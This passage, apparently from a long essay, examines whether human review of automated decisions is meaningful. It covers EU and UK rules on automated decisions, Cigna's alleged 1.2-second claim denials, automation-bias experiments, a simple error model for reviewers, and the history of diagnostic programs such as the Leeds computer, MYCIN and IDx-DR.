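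The ruling brought the rule closer to practice, but it did not specify how much reliance on a score counts as "strongly". A bank that follows the score in 70 cases out of 100 might be outside the rule. Banks could avoid the rule by having clerks overrule the score more often, whether or not this improved decisions, and Huq's evidence on probation officers suggests that it might not.

Adding a reviewer can even leave the applicant with less information. De Cooman and Dejaer argue that if a person effectively checks each case before the decision takes effect, as the EU's AI Act may require for credit scoring, the decision is no longer solely automated. The applicant then loses the GDPR right to learn the logic behind the score. Under the AI Act, she can get an explanation of the system's role in the decision, which is less than Article 3 of the French law provided in 1978.

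### Attempts to loosen Article 22

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations there may now fully automate most significant decisions without first showing that one of the three exceptions applies, though they still need a lawful basis for using the data. They must tell the person about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. The old approach remains mainly for decisions based even partly on sensitive data, which organisations may fully automate only under narrow conditions.

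The Act defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement". When organisations judge whether involvement was meaningful, they must consider how far profiling produced the result, and ministers can make regulations on what counts. The clerk's signature matters less to the loan applicant than before, because Britain has in effect replaced a final decision by a human with human review on request. If the clerk's involvement is meaningful, the provisions on automated decisions do not apply. Otherwise, the bank may still refuse her, provided it offers the safeguards.

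The European Commission has proposed a smaller step in the same direction. Its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law published in November 2025, would no longer phrase Article 22 as a right. It would instead allow a significant decision to rest solely on automated processing only where one of the same three grounds applies. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a draft dated 21 May, shows the Commission's wording together with changes by the member states' governments.

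AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objects that the "may only if" wording moves away from a general ban. Taken literally, it forbids the same decisions as "may not unless". The wording could still affect rulings, because judges tend to read exceptions to a right narrowly and might read the conditions of a permission more generously.

The Commission's change to the contract exception would matter more. Under the authorities' guidelines, automation is not "necessary" for a contract if there is an effective and less intrusive way to reach the decision. The authorities accepted that an employer with tens of thousands of applications might need a program to sift them, but a bank with ten loan applications a week would struggle to show such a need. Under the Commission's change, automation could count as necessary even if a person could have made the decision.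 An accompanying explanatory recital adds that a company choosing between equally effective automated methods should use the less intrusive one. Companies would no longer have to consider whether a person could decide instead, so the small bank could automate its refusals too. Applicants would still have the right to human intervention afterwards.

Governments in the Council first seemed ready to reject the changes to Article 22. EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, welcomed an early compromise that appeared to remove them in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). By May, the draft again included a revised article, which restored the words "shall have the right not to be subject to" a solely automated decision, with the three grounds as exceptions and the safeguards in place. But the draft still provided, at least in its recital, that an organisation is not prevented from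 automating a decision just because a human could make it.

On 21 October, the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced an agreed negotiating position. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. Most of the public argument concerned matters other than Article 22. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* summarises the agreed changes on personal data, AI training and cookies without mentioning the article. That omission is weak evidence about the article itself, and the May draft remains the better guide to what governments want from it, although they revised the package again before October.

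The European Parliament has not yet adopted a position on Article 22 or the rest of the package. Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, counts more than 1,000 amendments in Parliament, and Rudl reports that Parliament expects to settle its position in February. Negotiations with the Council can begin only after that. The 2016 wording of Article 22 remains in force until those negotiations produce a new law.

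The best argument for the Commission's change is that under a strict test of necessity the contract exception would hardly ever apply, because a person can make almost any lending decision given enough time. Companies also struggle to predict how a regulator will apply that test. Some applicants would rather have an answer in a minute than wait for a clerk who will probably follow the score anyway. In the recital, the Commission gives greater legal certainty as its reason, and the package as a whole aims to cut compliance costs. Neither reason depends on machines having become better than people at these decisions.

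Supporters of the wider reform think governments have weakened it too much. Svenskt Näringsliv, the Swedish employers' confederation, complains in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* that the Council is retreating from simplifying the GDPR. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) objects that several of the Commission's reforms have largely moved into recitals and regulators' guidance. Recitals influence how judges read a law but are not binding as its articles are, so a bank relying on one would have less of the certainty the Commission promised.

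EDRi (2026) warns that automated decisions could become the default in employment, credit and access to services, and that human intervention could become a formality. The first prediction is plausible because jobs, loans and many services involve contracts, and a company would no longer have to explain why a person could not decide. Whether human intervention would become a formality depends on how many people ask for it and what reviewers then do, and the wording of Article 22 does not control either of these.

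People also have to know enough to object. EDRi says the Commission's package would let organisations refuse or charge for more of the requests people make to see their own data. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026), which reports on a study by the European Trade Union Institute, notes that Uber drivers have used such requests to defend their rights at work. According to the study, the package would weaken the data rights of all workers in the EU, and the Commission proposed it without a full impact assessment. The omnibus does keep the duty to inform people about solely automated decisions. But that duty is less help to a worker who suspects that the manager's signature is a formality, because the employer will insist that a person decided. That worker needs access to the data, which the proposed limits would make harder to get.

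### Why American law rarely required a human

The United States never adopted a general federal rule like Article 22. A lender there may let a program refuse an applicant outright, but the lender must not discriminate unlawfully and must tell the applicant its main reasons. These duties are the same whether a clerk or a program makes the decision.

*The right to a human in the loop* (Jones, 2017) attributes the difference between European and American policy to their views of what automation does to people. European lawmakers saw automated judgement as a threat to the dignity of the person judged, so they gave that person a right to have a human involved. American policymakers promoted full automation as a way to establish fairness, and praised computers for their objectivity. On the American view, returning a loan officer to the process could bring back the prejudice that automation was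 meant to remove.

Her explanation fits the opening of the French law, with its concern for human identity, but it fits the later history less well. European legislators have allowed automated decisions about contracts since 1995. If dignity requires a human decision, it is hard to see why it should matter less when someone applies for a contract. Legislators seem to have weighed dignity against commercial convenience and, outside the courts, often chosen convenience.

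The American Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988 also limits reliance on computers, but it addresses errors in the data rather than the indignity of being judged by a machine. It generally requires federal agencies to verify information independently before they cut someone's benefits because a comparison of databases flagged that person. The agency must also give the person notice and a chance to contest the findings.

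California has recently come closer to the European approach. Its privacy regulations, which businesses must follow from January 2027, cover technology that makes significant decisions without human involvement. A person's involvement counts only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Companies in California, like those in Europe, can therefore avoid some duties by putting a person in the process, and regulators will have to find out what that person does.

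Elsewhere in the United States, if a program denies a woman a loan, she can generally learn the main reasons but cannot insist that anyone reconsider. In France, she can ask for a person to reconsider the decision, but only if she knows a program made it.

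## What a human reviewer adds when the machine decides first

If the loan applicant gets a person to review the refusal, the result depends on how long the reviewer spends on her file, what the file contains, and how often the reviewer is right when disagreeing with the program. Experiments have measured how well reviewers judge, and internal records from an American health insurer show how much time its reviewers spend.

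### Cigna's 1.2-second reviews

In 2021 a blood test confirmed that Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland with persistent bone pain, lacked vitamin D. His insurer, Cigna, refused to pay the $350 bill, and one of its medical directors signed a letter calling the test medically unnecessary. A 2023 investigation by ProPublica and the Capitol Forum found that the same director had refused about 60,000 claims in one month. Over two months of 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

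Many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. Cigna's program, PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis"), compares each test or treatment with a list of the illnesses for which Cigna accepts it, and flags mismatches. Former employees said that doctors then signed the refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one said. Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete, denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them, and said it had built the system to speed up payment. It has also said only a small subset of services goes through PxDx, as Hilton reports in *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*.

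Cigna used the system to cut costs. Under the ordinary procedure, in which a nurse screened a claim and a doctor reviewed it, a refusal could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna paid many of the cheaper claims. In 2014 it considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list, and estimated that it would refuse 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per refusal. With ordinary review, refusing those claims would probably have cost more than paying them. By making refusals expensive, the rule requiring a doctor had protected even patients whose claims no doctor saw, and PxDx removed that protection without changing the rule.

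The change was deliberate, since Cigna's executives designed the process and, according to a former official, the legal department approved it. The change did not depend on showing that the program could judge medical necessity as well as a doctor.

Patients sued, arguing that their insurance plans and California law promised them a decision by a doctor. Cigna replied that doctors did decide, because they used the program. Judge Dale Drozd of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected that reading of the plans in his *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He held that letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" contradicted the plans' plain language. He was ruling only on whether the case could proceed, so he assumed that the patients' allegations were true, including the 1.2 seconds.

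Three of the six patients lost their claims about the algorithm because they had no evidence that Cigna had used it on them. A Cigna medical officer swore that a separate letter accompanies every PxDx refusal, and none of the three had received one. Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* reports that patients in similar cases have the same trouble proving that an algorithm handled their claims.

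By August 2026 two named patients remained, and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages. In the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides proposed that the patients apply in October to represent a wider class. An earlier order had set the trial for November 2027. A separate class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

### How a final say becomes a formality

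Cigna planned its fast reviews. An institution can also arrive at them gradually, through changes that each look reasonable.

Suppose an officer handles 50 benefit applications a day and spends nine minutes on each. Her office buys a program that recommends decisions and, because it produces them quickly, starts sending her 500 cases a day. She now has 54 seconds per case, enough to read the recommendation but not the file. *Liable, but Not in Control?* (Wagner, 2019) cites an estimate by the EU's border agency that a border guard has on average 12 seconds to decide whether a traveller is legitimate. Wagner uses the term "quasi-automation" for processes in which people merely rubber-stamp what an otherwise automatic system proposes.

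The officer's software may also make it easier to agree than to disagree. She accepts a recommendation with one click, but to reject it she must write a reason and perhaps persuade her supervisor. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's annotations and corrected fewer of its errors when a correction took extra effort. The officer also risks more by disagreeing, because she can blame the program if she follows a bad recommendation but not if she overrules a good one. Speed targets add to the pressure. Cigna, for example, sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how many PxDx cases each had cleared.

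After a few years she has decided few cases from scratch and may no longer be good at it. Jones (2015), in *The Ironies of Automation Law*, recalls Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that automation meant to make an operator's life easier could make it harder. An operator who takes over only when the machine fails gets little practice and then has to handle the difficult cases. The evidence for lost skill is weaker than for the other steps. *Large language models in emergency medicine education*, for example, relies partly on opinion pieces and surveys when it warns that trainees' reasoning may weaken. Lost attention is easier to measure. Wagner cites studies in which drivers of partly self-driving cars needed about 10 seconds to regain basic control and 30 to 40 seconds for adequate control.

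By this point the officer might agree with the program in 98% of cases. Her manager can take this as proof that the program is reliable and send her more cases, but the figure would look the same if she had stopped checking.

### Experiments on automation bias

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, takes its clearest estimate of automation bias from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms using suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves, making the first 10 correct to build trust and 12 of the other 40 wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

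Those gaps combine the harm from bad advice with the help from good advice, and few hospitals would buy a product that was wrong 30% of the time. A 2025 study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, isolates the harm better because its nine readers assessed the same 20 brain scans with and without AI. Some of the AI's marks pointed to aneurysms that were not there. Inexperienced readers rated the scans with these false marks as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. With so few readers, the study gives only a rough idea of how much experience protects readers from false marks.

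People also reject correct advice. In the pathology experiment *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), AI improved the pathologists' overall performance, and automation bias in its purest form occurred about 7% of the time. The pathologists were reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted their first assessment, whether or not the suggestions were correct. Time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent, though there were few instances to compare, and it may have made the bias more severe. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy with the general public and found that both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice.

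Incentives may partly explain why studies disagree about automation bias. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found it and four that did not. In all four, experts did tasks from their own work. In five of the nine, paid online workers judged matters in which they had no stake, such as whether a defendant would reoffend, and such workers earn more by finishing quickly. A medical director with a quota has far more expertise than these workers but may have as little reason to check the machine's decision.

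### When review reduces errors

A reviewer can make decisions worse even without automation bias. Suppose a machine decides 100 cases and gets 5 wrong. If the reviewer corrects 2 of those errors but overturns 4 of the 95 correct decisions, errors rise from 5 to 7.

To generalise, let *e* be the share of cases the machine gets wrong, *c* the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and *w* the share of right answers that the reviewer wrongly overturns. The share of wrong decisions after review is *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*w*. Review helps only if *ec* is greater than (1 − *e*)*w*, or equivalently if *c*/*w* is greater than (1 − *e*)/*e*. If the machine errs in 5% of cases, the reviewer must be more than 19 times as likely to overturn a wrong answer as a right one. The reviewer in the example corrects 40% of wrong answers and overturns about 4.2% of right ones, a ratio of only 9.5.

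| Reviewer | Machine errors per 100 cases | Errors corrected | Right answers overturned | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reviewer | 5 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| More discerning reviewer | 5 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Original reviewer, worse machine | 20 | 8 | 3.4 | 15.4 |
| Original reviewer, better machine | 1 | 0.4 | 4.2 | 4.8 |

The original reviewer reduces errors when the machine errs in more than about 9.5% of cases and adds errors when it errs in fewer. A reviewer who was useful when an institution bought its first system may therefore do harm after an upgrade, even if they are as competent as before. A reviewer who accepts every machine decision leaves the errors at 5, so complete automation bias makes review useless but not harmful.

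A reviewer who introduces more mistakes than they correct can still reduce the total harm if some errors are worse than others. Suppose all 100 decisions are refusals to pay for treatment, and one wrongful refusal does as much harm as ten wrongful payments. If each wrongful payment counts as 1, the machine's 5 wrongful refusals count as 50. The original reviewer corrects 2 of them and wrongly approves 4 payments, which raises the number of mistakes from 5 to 7 but lowers the total harm to 30 + 4, or 34.

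Some evidence suggests that skilled people can perform worse than the machine they are using. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial that gave 50 physicians up to six written cases each. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% for physicians with access to a language model and 74% for those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. The physicians with access could consult the model as they liked and were not reviewing its decisions, but most of the model's advantage was lost when they made the diagnoses.

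### Lists of what each side is better at

The usual argument for adding a human reviewer is that people and machines have different strengths. Wagner traces this approach to lists that Paul Fitts published in 1951, which engineers call MABA-MABA lists, for "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Judgement appeared to Fitts to be unique to humans. If so, the obvious way to make up for a machine's lack of judgement is to have a person review its decisions.

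Crootof and colleagues call this the "MABA-MABA trap". They argue that combining a person and a machine creates problems that neither has alone. A doctor may be much better than PxDx at noticing an unusual patient, but not in 1.2 seconds and without opening the file. The list compares how a doctor and a program each normally work, but the rule creates a job that neither was doing before.

Combining people and machines can also produce better results than the list predicts. Jones describes a 2005 online chess tournament in which two amateurs using computers beat both grandmasters and a supercomputer. The amateurs were weaker players than the grandmasters but better at working with their machines. Chess programs have improved greatly since then, so this is poor evidence that people still add anything in chess, but it does suggest that the procedure for combining people and machines matters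 as much as their separate abilities.

Ben Green raises a more serious objection to such requirements in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argues that people generally cannot do the overseeing expected of them, so the policies legitimise flawed systems. An agency or vendor can answer a complaint that its tool is inaccurate or unfair by pointing out that an official makes the final decision. When the tool causes harm, that official takes the blame, although others chose the tool.

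The strength of this argument depends on whether the agency would have used the tool without the requirement. If legislators accepted the tool only because they were promised a human check, the requirement has done harm even if the reviewer catches a few errors. If the agency would have used the tool anyway, a mediocre reviewer may be better than none, provided the calculation above favours having one.

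### Apparent and actual involvement

Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019), in *Strange Loops*, distinguish whether a person has real influence over a decision from whether one appears to. In an ordinary trial, the judge both appears to decide and does. In a lottery, everyone can see that nobody decides. When a robot seems to steer itself but a remote driver controls it, they call this "faux automation". When people think a human is deciding but a machine has full control, they call it "skeuomorphic humanity", after the design term for imitating the look of an older object.

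If the allegations against Cigna are true, its signed letters belong in this last group. A patient who believes a doctor made the decision may spend an appeal disputing the doctor's reasoning when there was none. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues argue that the false appearance of human judgment also damages democratic control, because the public cannot debate whether it wants machines to make a kind of decision if it believes people are making it. They expect such appearances to last because companies and agencies that fear alienating users have an incentive to maintain them.

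The European rules on meaningful involvement are meant to prevent reviewers from simply signing off on the machine's decision, but an outsider sees the same letter whether the reviewer spent a second or an hour on it. Publishing how long reviewers take and how often they disagree with the machine would make it easier to tell whether their involvement is meaningful.

### Responsibility and a hearing

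Accuracy is only one reason to have a reviewer. Crootof and colleagues list others, including giving reasons for a decision, protecting the dignity of the person affected, taking responsibility, and slowing a process that would otherwise move too fast. A reviewer who raises the number of errors from 5 to 7 might still be worth having for one of these reasons. Cigna's old procedure, for instance, slowed decisions regardless of what its doctors thought of each claim.

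But most of these purposes require more than a signature. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out two conditions for real human control. The system's behaviour must respond to a person's reasons, and it must be traceable to someone who understood it and could influence it. A medical director who signs 60,000 refusals in a month cannot explain any particular one. Wagner suspects that the driver in a partly self-driving car is there largely to reassure the public and to be liable after an accident, even when no driver could have reacted in time. Holding people responsible for what they could not control is unfair to them, and it lets those who did have control escape responsibility.

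A hearing also takes time. When van Terheyden appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, which he could hardly have documented without a test. He then went to a reviewer independent of Cigna, who considered facts that PxDx did not use. After reading his medical record, the reviewer found the test necessary, and Cigna paid more than seven months after the test.

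Human reviewers would have more time for each case if they reviewed only those in which someone objects. But Cigna estimated that 5% of patients would appeal a PxDx refusal. At that rate, about 285,000 of the 300,000 refusals would go unchallenged. If Cigna's doctors spent the 100 hours they had used for signing refusals on the remaining 15,000 instead, each case would get 24 seconds. Giving even those 15,000 patients a real hearing would cost the company much more.

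### Designs that make review more effective

An institution can reduce errors without finding better reviewers by choosing which cases they see. Suppose the machine flags 20 of its 100 decisions as uncertain, and 4 of its 5 errors are among them. If the original reviewer checks only those 20, correcting 40% of the errors and overturning 4.2% of the right answers as before, total errors fall from 5 to about 4. Reviewing all 100 had raised the total to 7. The reviewer also has five times as long for each case. This works only if the machine's confidence is a good predictor of its mistakes, and if the cases it flags are easier for people than for the machine.

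Another option is to have reviewers record their own decision before they see the machine's. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research showing that this reduces over-reliance. But the pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* clung to their first assessments even when the AI was right, so this approach may replace over-reliance on the machine with over-reliance on a first judgment. It also removes most of the savings in work, because someone has to decide every case from scratch. It makes most sense where accepting a wrong recommendation would have serious consequences.

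According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations of a machine's answer reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task unaided, but can otherwise increase it. If the explanation includes a misread date of birth, the reviewer can check the date. If it is only that an applicant resembles past defaulters, the reviewer has nothing to check but may find the score more convincing. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of AI in medical education, likewise reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

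Managers can also make disagreeing with the machine as easy as agreeing, by asking for a short reason either way and no longer ranking reviewers on speed. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* treats oversight as a problem of organisational design first and screen design second. Green goes further and would move the burden from the individual reviewer to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it at all, show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works, and obtain public approval.

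To produce that evidence, an agency could mix cases with known answers into a reviewer's normal workload and count how many wrong recommendations the reviewer corrects and how many right ones they overturn. It would need to repeat the test whenever the machine changed, because a more accurate machine requires a more discerning reviewer. If the reviewer fails, the agency can change the job, for example by assigning fewer cases and providing more information, before concluding that the machine should decide alone.

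## Capability and liability in medical diagnosis

Doctors began comparing diagnostic programs with their own performance in the early 1970s, so medicine has a long record of whether people hand over decisions once machines become good enough. The first programs did very well, but doctors kept making the diagnoses.

### Abdominal pain in Leeds

For eleven months of 1971, a team led by the surgeon F. T. de Dombal used a computer to diagnose patients with sudden abdominal pain at the General Infirmary in Leeds, alongside the doctors treating them. These diagnoses are urgent and difficult. Surgeons who operate for suspected appendicitis may cut open a patient who does not have it, but if they wait, an inflamed appendix may burst.

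The program used Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising probabilities when new evidence arrives, and stored how often each symptom occurs in each of seven conditions. Among the Leeds patients, 28% turned out to have appendicitis and 49% had unexplained pain, so before any examination appendicitis was about 0.57 times as likely as unexplained pain. Suppose a type of tenderness occurs in 70% of people with appendicitis and 20% of people with unexplained pain. If a patient has it, the odds of appendicitis relative to unexplained pain rise by a factor of 70/20, or 3.5, making appendicitis about twice as likely. The program repeated this for every finding and every condition, then printed the probabilities.

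The team entered into the computer what the registrar, a middle-ranking hospital doctor, had found on first seeing each patient. They hid the output from the doctors and waited for the final diagnosis, which usually came from an operation. The computer's most probable diagnosis was right for 279 of 304 patients, or 91.8%. The most senior doctor to see each patient was right in 79.6% of cases and the registrars in 77.0%. House surgeons, the most junior, were right in 72.2% of the 266 cases they diagnosed.

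If anything, the comparison favoured the senior doctors, who often examined the patient hours after the registrar, when the signs had become clearer. The team also counted as computer errors eight patients whose illnesses were not on the program's list and two whose findings the doctors could not agree on. The computer recognised 84 of the 85 cases of appendicitis, and the senior doctors 75. If the surgeons had always followed the computer's diagnoses, they would have operated needlessly on six patients instead of more than twenty.

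The doctors themselves improved during the trial. In an extended series of 552 patients, the share of appendices that burst before surgery fell from 36% to 4%. After the trial closed in August 1972, the share gradually rose back towards its old level.

In *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain*, Adams, Chan and colleagues (1986) tried the idea on a much larger scale, with more than 250 doctors and 16,737 patients in eight centres. This time the doctors could see the computer's advice. Their initial diagnoses were right 45.6% of the time before the computers arrived and 65.3% afterwards. A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of the advice from that of the careful form-filling and feedback that came with it, but hospitals had good reason to want all three together.

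### MYCIN's rules and a blinded test

Stanford researchers built MYCIN in the 1970s using several hundred if-then rules instead of a table of frequencies. One rule, in paraphrase, is that if the infection is in the blood, the sample came from a normally sterile part of the body, and the bacteria probably entered through the gut, then there is evidence of strength 0.7 that they are *Bacteroides*.

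The program worked backwards from its goal. To recommend a drug, it had to identify the likely organisms, so it looked for rules whose conclusions named an organism, then for rules that could establish the conditions of the first set. When no rule could supply a fact, it displayed a question for the doctor. The *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation*, dated June 1978, shows what the doctor saw at the terminal while typing an answer to each question in turn.

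MYCIN also calculated how certain its conclusions were. If the doctor was 0.9 certain of the weakest condition in the *Bacteroides* rule, the program multiplied that by the rule's strength of 0.7 to get 0.63. A second rule that pointed to the same organism with strength 0.4 then added four-tenths of the remaining 0.37, raising the total to about 0.78. Experts had set the strengths by judgement. Once the program had a list of plausible organisms, it searched for drugs that would cover them and checked for problems such as allergies. A doctor who doubted the advice could ask which rules had produced it.

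Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN’s Advice*, tested the program on ten difficult cases of meningitis in which doctors had to choose drugs before they knew the cause. Five Stanford specialists, a research fellow in infectious diseases, a resident (a doctor in training) and a medical student prescribed from the same written summaries. Eight outside experts then rated all the prescriptions and the treatment each patient had received. The experts did not know who had written each prescription or that one prescriber was a program.

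| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable", out of 80 | Cases acceptable to most experts, out of 10 | Cases where the drugs missed a treatable cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Average of the five specialists | 44.4 (55.5%) | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Doctors who had treated the patients | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
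| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

With only ten cases, the difference of two ratings between MYCIN and the best specialist is not meaningful, but the program was clearly working at a specialist's level. The experts also disagreed with one another. In one case MYCIN prescribed penicillin, as four of the eight experts would have done, but the other four marked it unacceptable because they would have added a second drug. With such disagreement, even the best prescriber could not expect a score near 100%, which is what Moor meant by fuzzy standards in his essay on computer decisions, published the same year.

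### Why doctors went on diagnosing

Neither program could examine a patient. In Leeds, a registrar had to press on the abdomen, ask about the pain and decide what counted as tenderness before the computer could calculate anything. Yu and colleagues tested MYCIN on histories that a physician had written up. The programs matched or beat doctors at weighing the evidence, but doctors still had to collect it. Because a doctor was still needed, using the computer saved the hospital no salary and gave the doctor an extra task.

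Using these diagnostic systems took considerable work. De Dombal's team found that clinicians were reluctant and clumsy computer users, so it designed a plain-English paper form that required no knowledge of computing. MYCIN took more effort to use because its users had to stop and type during an urgent case.

The University of Pittsburgh began developing INTERNIST-1, a diagnostic program for all of internal medicine, in 1971. *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis* (Miller, 2010) describes an evaluation that Miller and his colleagues published in 1982, using notoriously hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The program did impressively but could not properly represent the order in which symptoms had appeared. Pain that starts around the navel, moves to the lower right abdomen within hours and is followed by fever suggests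 appendicitis, while years of fever and lower-right pain, followed by pain around the navel, suggest Crohn's disease. INTERNIST-1 recorded these two histories almost identically, apart from marking the pain as acute or chronic.

Expanding its knowledge to fix this was daunting. Describing one disease took a volunteer two to four weeks of full-time work and required reading 50 to 250 articles. Jack Myers, the physician who led the effort, said he had already given the project ten years and did not have another hundred to give.

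By 1990 two of INTERNIST-1's developers, Miller and Masarie, had concluded that they had misjudged what doctors wanted. Their paper that year, *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems*, uses "oracle" for a program that takes in the facts of a case and gives a diagnosis while the doctor waits. They thought this ambitious model had contributed to the poor acceptance of diagnostic programs. Their successor to INTERNIST-1, Quick Medical Reference, kept the earlier program's knowledge base but let doctors consult it as they wished. *Knowledge-Based Systems in Medicine* describes Quick Medical Reference as much more interactive and more under the user's control.

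Professional pride may explain some of the resistance, since an oracle leaves its user little to do but obey. But Miller's history of the project also gives a sound medical reason for treating such programs as aids to doctors rather than replacements. Diagnosis can take a long time, and doctors sometimes learn what is wrong only by seeing whether a treatment works. A program that gives one answer at one moment does not fit that process well, even if the answer is accurate. Even programs designed as aids did not become standard in medicine. In *Medical diagnostic decision-support systems*, Miller (1994) agreed that no single diagnostic system was in widespread use, though he thought people who kept repeating this underrated the state of the art.

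Liability's role in these years is harder to establish. Yu and colleagues listed legal implications among the questions their study left open, together with cost and whether doctors would accept the program. A doctor who followed bad advice from MYCIN would probably have had to answer for it as if it were their own idea, which is a reason for caution. But nobody was proposing to let these programs decide. De Dombal's team compared its computer to a stethoscope, an aid that a doctor may ignore. Despite the programs' specialist-level accuracy, doctors did not use them widely, even as advisers. Whether a hospital would have refused to let one decide is unknown, because no hospital had to consider it.

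### Permission to advise and permission to diagnose

The 21st Century Cures Act, which the US Congress passed in December 2016, exempts some diagnostic software from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must give its recommendations to health professionals, work from ordinary medical information and not analyse medical images or signals. It must also let professionals independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on the recommendation itself.

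MYCIN, which could list the rules behind its advice, would have fitted this exemption fairly well. A neural network that reads X-rays does not, both because it analyses images and because it usually cannot show its reasoning in a form a doctor could check. The Act thus gives software companies a commercial reason to leave the final decision to a doctor, since doing so may spare them the expense of a regulator's review. But the exemption depends on what the doctor is able to review, and a doctor with 54 seconds per case may not actually review any of it.

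Software that diagnoses by itself takes the more expensive route. In April 2018 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, which checks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye that can lead to blindness. A staff member at a family doctor's practice photographs the patient's eyes. The software then either refers the patient to an eye specialist or advises another test in 12 months, and no doctor reads the images.

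The trial behind the decision recruited 900 people with diabetes at ten American primary care sites. For 819 of them, the researchers could compare the software's answer with that of an expert reading centre, which had more detailed images. IDx-DR detected 87.2% of the people with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of the rest. The researchers had set minimum targets of 85% and 82.5% in advance. At those detection and clearance rates, if 200 of every 1,000 patients have the disease, the software catches about 174, misses 26 and sends 74 people to a specialist unnecessarily.

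The IDx-DR trial did not test the software against doctors, so it did not show that the software was better than an ophthalmologist. It did not need to show this, because many people with diabetes skip their yearly eye examination, and for them the alternative to the software was often no examination.

The company, founded by the ophthalmologist Michael Abràmoff, also accepted liability for the system's errors when clinics used it as directed, and it carried malpractice insurance. This removed an obstacle that approval did not, because a family doctor generally cannot read a retinal photograph well enough to check the software and would be unwise to take responsibility for its diagnosis. The American Medical Association adopted the same principle in 2019, saying that makers of autonomous diagnostic systems must accept liability for failures and misdiagnoses.

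The FDA had based its authorisation on the trial, so capability did matter. But the test covered only one disease, in adults not already diagnosed with it, and had only two useful results. Unlike the Leeds computer, IDx-DR also had a camera that supplied its evidence directly, and a practice assistant could learn to operate it in a few hours. The billing code for this type of automated eye test came into effect only in 2021.

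### American rules in 2026

The FDA loosened its guidance on advisory software in January 2026. Its 2022 guidance had treated a program as a medical device if it gave a doctor one specific recommendation instead of a list of options. Under the new guidance, the agency does not intend to enforce device requirements against such a program if only one option is medically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions for exemption. A doctor must still be able to review the basis for the recommendation. But a single answer is easier to accept without thought than a list the doctor has to choose from, which brings exempt software closer to Miller and Masarie's oracle.

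Utah went further the same month and let an AI renew prescriptions without a doctor's approval. A company called Doctronic began the pilot under an agreement that suspends some of the state's ordinary rules. Its AI questions patients with long-term conditions and can renew their prescriptions for about 190 common drugs, but not for controlled substances such as opioids. Doctors were to check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the software issued any alone. Like the maker of IDx-DR, Doctronic obtained malpractice insurance for its system's decisions.

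Renewing a prescription is a limited decision, since a doctor has already made the diagnosis and chosen the drug. It can still go wrong if the patient has developed a new condition or started taking something else. But requiring a doctor for each renewal takes up doctors' time, and patients who cannot get an appointment may stop taking their medicine.

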